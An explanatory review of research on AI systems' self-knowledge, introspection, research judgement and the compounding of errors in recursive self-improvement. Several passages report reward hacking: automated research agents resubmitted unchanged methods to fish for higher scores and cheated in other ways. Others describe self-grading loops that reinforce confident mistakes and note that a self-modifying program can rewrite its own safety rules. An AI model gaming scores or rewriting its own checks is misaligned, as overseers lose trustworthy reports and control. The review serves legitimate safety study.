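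Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT and Gemini review each other's repairs on 25 tasks. Both models preferred GPT's repairs, by similar margins: GPT gave its own an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT had succeeded more often on the full set of 100 tasks, so part of its apparent favouritism may have been a correct judgement. Both models were also far too confident about the other's repairs, so a preference for their own work cannot explain most of the overconfidence.

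### Newer models and experience of failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested whether more capable models assess themselves better, using models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at making this distinction. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, though several of them still made the distinction better than most of the Claude models.

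To see whether models learn from failure, Barkan and colleagues offered each one nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it completed the programming task and lost $1 if it failed. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model kept a record of its earlier contracts and their results.

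GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, but no better at telling the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. Being more selective pays off if a model can tell them apart at all. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in the half it is more confident about and 40% of the rest. Accepting all of them earns nothing, but accepting only the first half earns 20 cents per accepted contract.

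The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience, but every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

In a third experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of longer software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others. By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fall. Their experiment used different models and tasks, and they told the reviewer to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

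People are not necessarily better at predicting their own accuracy. Barkan and colleagues cite experiments by Cash and colleagues in which language models predicted their own accuracy on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. The programming experiments did not include the same test for human programmers.

### Models released in 2026

There is less evidence on newer models, but it supports the same conclusion. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks. Before starting, every model predicted more success than it achieved. The gap was 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the models lowered their predictions by less than their success fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. A model that improves itself is likely to move on to harder tasks, where this pattern would make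 its predictions worse.

These gaps are averages, so they don't show whether a model could tell which tasks it would fail. Even a good discrimination score can mislead, because it may reflect more than foresight, according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026). An agent can score well just by recognising which tasks are obviously harder or, if long attempts usually fail, by losing confidence as the steps add up. Neither skill would help it choose between two equally difficult changes to its own code.

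Also in October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents know how long their work takes, a simpler kind of self-knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly expected tasks to take longer than they did. They could estimate afterwards how long a task had taken, but they relied heavily on clues in the record of their work. When the researchers removed those clues, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable, mostly on short questions. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to work out how much time has passed from evidence, much as an outside observer would.

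### Training a model to know its limits

The experiments described so far asked models for estimates without training them to give good ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. The researchers first had each model attempt every question five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used the results as training labels.

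The simplest method trained the models to reproduce the labels, which often ruined the ability they were supposed to judge. On average, the models kept only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. One model matched the original labels more and more closely while its ability to solve the questions declined, so it was describing its earlier ability rather than its current one.

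Reinforcement learning worked better. The models wrote out their reasoning and made a choice, and training rewarded choices that matched the label. The models kept essentially all their performance, and their choices were usually better than those from the other training methods.

A model can also get its overall success rate right and still choose badly which questions to answer itself. One version, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to answer 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, while always answering would have been right 81.8% of the time. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

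These were small models answering short questions, and the results may not carry over to agents doing research. The results do show that useful self-assessment can be learned, at least when someone can check the answers. But each time a system's abilities change, what it has learned about itself can become out of date. Yang and colleagues had to retest every model after training to find out what it could now do.

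### Asking about effort instead of confidence

It may be more useful to ask models about effort or ability than about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026), 12 models completed 38 kinds of task and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had required and their ability to do it. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks. For recalling facts, ability and confidence were more useful, probably because remembering something wrongly takes no more effort than remembering it correctly.

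The best scale for each model raised its discrimination score by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best scale after seeing the results, whereas a user would have to choose one beforehand.

A further experiment let the models skip difficult questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 32% right with no further instructions, 35% when it first considered its confidence, and 39% when it considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52% to 53%. Its ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it seldom skipped those questions, which shows that a system can have some knowledge of its limits and fail to act on it.

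Such ratings may not show that a model is observing its own work, since it might just have learned from its training data that certain kinds of question are hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found some evidence against this simpler explanation. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and reported effort still predicted failure after they controlled for answer length and an outside rating of difficulty. They consider this evidence preliminary because they did not look inside the models.

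### Can a model observe its own internal states?

Introspection is a system's access to its own internal states. It could in principle help a model detect that it had guessed an answer rather than worked it out. But a model's description of its own thinking is weak evidence of introspection, because the model can imitate the many human descriptions of thinking in its training data.

Researchers can test a model for introspection by changing its internal state and checking whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was asked about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern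 that represented dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

An attempt counted as successful only if the model reported an injected thought, identified it correctly, and did so before using the word itself. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the thought from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they had not just made it more agreeable.

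The model still usually failed. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model write repeatedly about the injected word or write incoherently. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

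Another experiment tested whether models remember what they intended to say. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations just before that point, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect, so its answer seems to have depended on a trace of its earlier state. The model also invented reasons for choosing a word it had not chosen, which shows that a report with a real internal cause can still be false.

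### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Researchers have since found similar effects in models that anyone can download, though the effects depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (February 2026) describes signs of detection in three such models. In Llama-3.3-70B, detection was 75% accurate with no background information but 38% accurate when the prompt included a document about how models might introspect. The same kind of document improved detection in Qwen-32B.

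A model might also detect that its state is unusual without detecting that someone has altered it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's design. They left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain word. A model that could detect changes to its activations should have been able to distinguish these trials from injections.

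Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed the original test, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They concluded that the original test cannot distinguish introspection from a general sensitivity to anything odd. They could not run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

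General sensitivity would explain how a model detects an injection, but not how it names the right word. However, according to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argued in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026) that models can detect an injection without being able to identify its content. Lindsey's successful trials with Claude required both detection and identification, so it is unclear how much his result depends on the particular models.

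Researchers also disagree about whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their judgements about language and found no such advantage after accounting for similarity between models. If Song and colleagues are right, a system's assessment of its own work may be no better informed than a similar system's.

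Even reliable detection of injected words would be far from sufficient for self-improvement. A system deciding whether to trust a proposed change has to know whether the reasoning behind it was sound. An error in reasoning may produce no unusual internal state, especially if the system makes that error routinely.

### Von Neumann's machines and the introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a system must reach an "introspection threshold", the point at which its model of itself is sufficiently complete, before it can keep improving without outside help. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have descendants that are at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann thought that each generation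 of machines would be simpler than the last unless the machines were above a critical level of complexity, where they could build others at least as complex as themselves.

His design for a self-reproducing machine has three working parts and a blueprint of all three:

1. The controller tells the copier to duplicate the blueprint.
2. The controller tells the constructor to build a new machine by following one copy of the blueprint.
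3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

The blueprint serves as both instructions and data, as in a self-copying program. If a random change to the blueprint adds something useful, later generations inherit it.

Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program obtains its own source code, simulates running it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified version as its successor. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Von Neumann's machine needs a description of its structure, but they argue that a self-improving system must also be able to predict how it will behave, where it will make mistakes and what a change would do.

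### What the threshold argument proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable starting program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications, including changes to the parts that evaluate and modify it. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show that the program will improve. The result also means that no safety rule within the program's own code is permanently protected. Such a rule would have to be enforced by something the program cannot rewrite.

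Zhang and colleagues also argue the converse, that any finite program able to make any chosen change to itself must contain a complete description of itself and a part that can interpret it. Their proof assumes that the program has no outside source for its own code. A coding agent on an ordinary computer has one, since it can read its files from the disk, which they count as outside help. The proof also assumes that each change involves writing out the whole program again. A program that could overwrite a single line in place would not need to reproduce the rest.

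The threshold is a conjecture. In its formal version, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the self-simulating design. Zhang and colleagues say that this design would not guarantee steady improvement, which also depends on how the system evaluates and chooses changes. Their broader, informal claim is that systems below the threshold will accumulate errors and stall, while those above it will continue to make real gains. None of the theorems establishes this broader claim, and a program can contain a perfect copy of its own code without being able to judge whether the code is any good.

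The analogy with von Neumann is also weakest on the point most important to the conjecture, because his machines can copy themselves and improve without predicting their own behaviour. His copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and useful changes spread because the machines that have them reproduce more successfully. Living things likewise became more complex through variation and selection, long before any of them could study themselves. This suggests that a system with a poor model of itself might still improve if something outside it reliably selected the better versions. Zhang and colleagues would not call such a system fully autonomous, so the conjecture may be mainly about how much a system can improve without outside selection.

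One view is that present language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. An agent may be able to rewrite the software around a language model, but it normally cannot inspect the billions of numbers inside the model, because there are far too many to fit in the text it can read at once. The experiments on overconfidence and injected thoughts fit this description. They do not show that poor self-knowledge makes attempts at self-improvement stall, because the same systems often also lack good outside feedback.

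Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a system a separate record of its abilities and typical failures, which it would update as it changed. The record would be incomplete, but it would allow a direct test of their idea. Researchers could give two otherwise identical systems the same tasks, computing power and outside feedback, provide only one with an accurate record of itself, and see which kept improving longer. Zhang and colleagues report no experiments of their own and leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

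## Are AI systems as good at judging research as at carrying it out?

To design a successor, an AI system must run experiments well and also decide which questions deserve effort, when an approach has failed and whether a result is real. Studies published in 2026 suggest that current systems carry out research much better than they make these decisions, except where an automatic score measures their performance.

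Suppose one idea in 20 leads to a better successor, and each idea takes a week to test. A system that picks ideas at random needs 20 weeks on average to find a good one. If it could recognise half of the bad ideas in advance, it would need about ten and a half. Running experiments ten times faster would help more, reducing the average to two weeks. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But a faster system still needs to judge whether a result is real, because otherwise it will also adopt its mistakes faster.

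### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

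The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for computing, web access and six days, including a one-day extension. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

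The agents did not struggle with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The original authors even found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents did badly at deciding which hypotheses to keep. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because the early results looked good. The detector agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

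The experiments were too small to justify giving up on a method. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working. A small experiment would detect a real benefit 30% of the time, and would report a benefit 5% of the time if there were none. A negative result should then lower the chance that the method works only from 50% to 42%.

The agents were more careful with positive results. The personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget and dropped its main claim when the comparison didn't support it. The detector agent checked the statistics behind a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its results. The agents were thus fairly good at judging whether a success was real but poor at judging failures.

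### What the agents did with their own reviews

Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human graders. For example, the graders of the personas paper objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the character traits it studied. The AI reviewer had called the same traits "the friendliest possible case".

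The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a different approach, although both had the time and money to do so. According to the trade publication R&D World, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents emphasized the one outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

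As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't establish that the model could judge research but failed to act on its judgement. That would resemble Gemini 3 Flash, which could often tell which of its answers would be wrong but seldom skipped those questions. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that couldn't tell good papers from bad and rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright. This may have made small revisions look sufficient.

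Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they doubt runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged weak negative results. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later test of research agents, addresses some of these problems by having the original author supply the research direction and the grading criteria, so a poor result is less likely to reflect a poor choice of idea or a grader's change of mind.

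No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the time limit. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents did not use the time they had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later attempted the detector question and produced a similarly weak paper. Unlike the earlier agents, it spent its budget too quickly, using all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

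### Choosing between two proposals

A whole research project requires many skills besides judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) isolates a single decision, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. A model is right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

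The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. When they counted only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the human figure was 83%.

Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs, chance typically shifts a score by about 5 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed, the best would probably still have scored about 60%. There is some reason to think that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time. Even so, the test is weak evidence that any model can do this task, though it is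 stronger evidence that no model does it as well as people.

Some of the errors were systematic. Each proposal answered a particular question, and the models focused on how well it did so, even though the instructions told both people and models not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

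Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, counting judgements at every level of confidence. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with such quick judgements may sometimes be right.

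One way around this is to compare models' ideas with the research that people went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not spotted opportunities that people missed. The comparison somewhat favours people, because researchers seldom publish failed ideas.

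### 129 moments when a researcher went off course

Anthropic has published a more favourable result. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it identified a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

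Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

These figures don't show that the newer model has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose researchers choose well at 90% of decision points and a model at 64%. The researchers have better judgement, but a comparison limited to the 10% of points where they chose badly could still show the model choosing better 64% of the time. The selected moments may also be harder than most, which would lower the model's score. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like and uses the researchers' choices only as a fixed standard for comparing models over time.

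The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments, and it is larger than chance would usually produce with 129 cases. The judge is a weakness, though. It had information about the detour that the researcher's choice led to, but it could only predict where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. If newer models write suggestions that sound better to another Claude, their scores could rise even if their judgement hasn't improved.

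### Beating researchers where a score exists

AI systems do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The best methods also reduced the behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw.

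For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out. The agents learned from every score, whereas the human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The study excluded 2.4% of runs for this and other kinds of cheating. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities.

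A second comparison is more informative about judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not lead to better results. The agents may choose directions as well as experienced researchers do, or the starting point may hardly matter when an agent can test a new method every half hour and abandon whatever scores badly.

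Anthropic reports a similar success from April 2026, on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had again chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

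### Does judgement lag, or do models lack feedback?

Anthropic suggests that research taste could be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, models should get better at judging research as their other abilities improve. The results on the 129 moments fit this explanation, but those on *TASTE* do not. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on it, although they were among the most capable models of August 2026 at working as agents.

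The other possibility is that models have too little feedback to learn from. When someone debugs a training run, the next experiment often shows within hours whether a guess was right. Testing a research proposal may take months, and most proposals are never tested. This could explain why models improved at suggesting next steps while remaining poor at choosing between proposals.

The success of the automated researchers also fits this explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because an agent that can try 150 methods doesn't need good judgment about which to try first.

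The agents in the shadow evaluations failed despite plenty of feedback, but that feedback came as reviews, which are harder to use than scores. A score shows which of two versions is better. To use a review, an agent has to decide which criticism matters most, and these agents lack the judgement to do that.

Developers could try to supply better feedback in training. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, each with the reviewers' scores for soundness. But a model trained on such labels would learn to predict reviewers, who are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

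Newer models still show this weakness. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and data analysis in a biology exercise. But it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Even where a score exists, someone has to choose what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that when agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests, so choosing several varied benchmarks was part of the success. A system that improved itself without people would have to make that choice, and no score would show whether it had chosen well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research this hard to check could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.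 The developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it was not.

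## What happens to errors when a system improves itself many times?

When a system adopts a bad change, its successor evaluates the next proposal, so one mistake can make later mistakes more likely. Good changes can build on each other in the same way. The outcome depends on how many of the system's proposals are good and how well its acceptance test separates them from the bad ones, and both can change as the system does.

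### A hundred proposals

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself, 30 of which are improvements. Its test accepts 90% of the improvements and 30% of the rest, so the system adopts 27 good changes and 21 bad ones. If each good change is worth +1 and each bad one −1, the system gains 6 points, an average of 0.06 per proposal. The table shows how this average changes if good ideas become scarce, if accepted changes weaken the test, or if the system uses a stricter test.

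| Situation | Good proposals | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Accepted changes that are good | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% | +0.06 |
| Good ideas scarce | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | −0.18 |
| Test weakened | 30% | 90% | 40% | 49% | −0.01 |
| Stricter test | 30% | 50% | 5% | 81% | +0.115 |
| Stricter test, good ideas scarce | 10% | 50% | 5% | 53% | +0.005 |

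When good proposals become scarce, the system gets worse even though its test is as accurate as before. The original test produces a gain only if more than a quarter of proposals are good. The stricter test rejects half of the good proposals, but it still roughly breaks even when only 10% of all proposals are good.

Luck matters less as the number of proposals grows. At the starting point in the table, the system has about a one-in-six chance of being worse off after 100 proposals, but less than a 1% chance after 1,000. More proposals stop helping in this way once a change weakens the test, because that change affects every later decision.

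Running the test three times and following the majority result could raise the average gain from 0.06 to 0.14 if the test has a 30% chance of accepting any given bad change each time it runs. If it always accepts the same 30% of bad changes, repeating it doesn't help. Lu proved that repeated independent checks become more reliable, but noted that the proof does not cover repeated calls to an AI judge whose errors are correlated.

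The example leaves out a lot. Most bad changes might do almost no harm, while a single one that disables the test could be ruinous. Changes can also interact. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which edits to an agent's shared instructions interfered with its earlier tasks. The example also assumes that the system can't undo a bad change, but a system that keeps its old versions can return to one.

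Real acceptance rates may be worse than the invented ones. Pu and colleagues report that the ordinary tests for one small coding agent rejected only 25% of revisions that altered its behaviour, while a set of tests chosen by a search program rejected 60%. The ordinary tests missed many changes, though not every change in behaviour is harmful.

Good proposals may also be rare. Agents can save written procedures, called skills, for later use. Chen and colleagues report that skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on one benchmark, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

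### When a test wears out

A test can become less informative even if nobody changes it. Suppose a coding agent tests every proposed change to itself on the same 100 tasks. Some changes will pass because they happen to suit those tasks, and later changes will build on them. The score then increasingly measures how well the agent fits those 100 tasks.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes of false acceptances. The first two are choosing the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones, and running more tests, which creates more chances for error. Standard statistical corrections can deal with both, but they assume that the candidates do not depend on the test tasks. The third cause is that a system breaks this assumption when it uses earlier results to design new candidates.

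The REUSE method gives the component that proposes changes a record of which candidate was accepted, if any, but never the scores. The test tasks can influence later proposals only through this short record of decisions. REUSE counts every record that could have arisen so far and divides a fixed allowance for error among them. With an allowance of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement. Moser and colleagues proved that the measured score can rise while the true score falls, and the guarantee does not rule this out because it covers only the kind of task in the test.

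REUSE requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. With a 5% allowance and eight candidates per round, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect in round 100, after five accepted changes, is about 2.6 times as large as in round 1. Detecting improvements in round 100 as small as those detectable in round 1 would take 6.6 times as many test tasks. This is a problem for a system that has already made its largest improvements, since those that remain are probably smaller.

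Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small language model that spent 200 rounds adjusting a program for classifying forest cover. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. But REUSE's final results were only about as good as those of the best other method, so the false acceptances may have done little harm in this experiment.

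### Is checking easier than doing?

A system that judges its own work can improve if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it for a model that writes several answers and a checker that chooses one. The gap is positive if the chosen answer is right more often than a single answer from the model would be.

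*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that the model's answers must vary, because a checker can't pick out better answers if they are all the same. A positive gap is likely when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku puzzle, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

The simplest checker treats the model's most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a positive gap from this method on three test datasets, but the method can also make a model worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread over many different wrong answers, the most common answer will usually be right, given enough attempts. But if the model's wrong answers are all the same, the most common answer will usually be wrong, and training on it would teach the model to make that mistake every time.

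In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved under what conditions self-checking helps in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. In this model, a system proposes a step, checks it, and tries again until it accepts one, with no limit on attempts. The final answer is correct only if every accepted step is correct.

Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct. Let e₋ be the chance that the system rejects a correct step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The proportion of accepted steps that are correct is:

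**μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]**

Without checking, the proportion would be μ. A little algebra shows that checking does at least as well exactly when:

**e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1**

Any check that accepts correct steps more often than wrong ones helps. If its two error rates, for rejecting correct steps and accepting wrong ones, add up to 1, it is no better than guessing. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct and a problem takes ten steps. Without checking, the system solves the problem 11% of the time. If it rejects 10% of correct steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones, 92% of accepted steps are correct, and it solves the problem 45% of the time.

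The original test in the table has the same error rates, so it easily meets this condition. Without a test, the system would adopt every proposal and lose an average of 0.40 per proposal when 30% are good, or 0.80 when 10% are good. The test helps in both cases, but the system still gets worse in the second. Yu and colleagues' condition shows when checking beats accepting everything, which is the right comparison for a system that has to give an answer. A system considering changes to itself can also make no changes, so its test should be compared with that option too.

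Yu and colleagues tested their ideas on very small models that did multiplication and Sudoku. Self-checking improved accuracy in all but the smallest models. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers in multiplication. This made the models' checking more lenient rather than more discriminating: they became less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to accept wrong ones. Leniency helped because rejecting a correct step wastes one of a limited number of attempts. Accuracy rose on problems of familiar sizes but hardly changed on larger ones.

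### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

Chen and colleagues' ranking of feedback has four levels, from most to least reliable.

| Feedback | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | They apply to few tasks |
| Results of running the work | Software tests, compilers, benchmarks | A faulty program can pass |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Their judgement is limited, and training can exploit their errors |
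| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | They are the easiest to game |

Chen and colleagues report that systems with more reliable feedback generally improved themselves more in the papers they surveyed, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The feedback may not be the only cause, because the tasks also differ. For example, mathematics has proof checkers and programming has software tests, but research plans rarely have either.

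In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. By the end, revisions changed the answers 55% less than at the start. A single verification step in the third round made the revisions substantial again. However, the experiment measured how much the answers changed, and a good answer should need less revision over time.

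### Four ways a loop can fail

Chen and colleagues call the first type of failure a self-confirming loop, in which a model that grades its own work may approve its mistakes. In a study by Tan and colleagues, rewards that depended on a model's confidence gave too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforced the errors the model was surest of.

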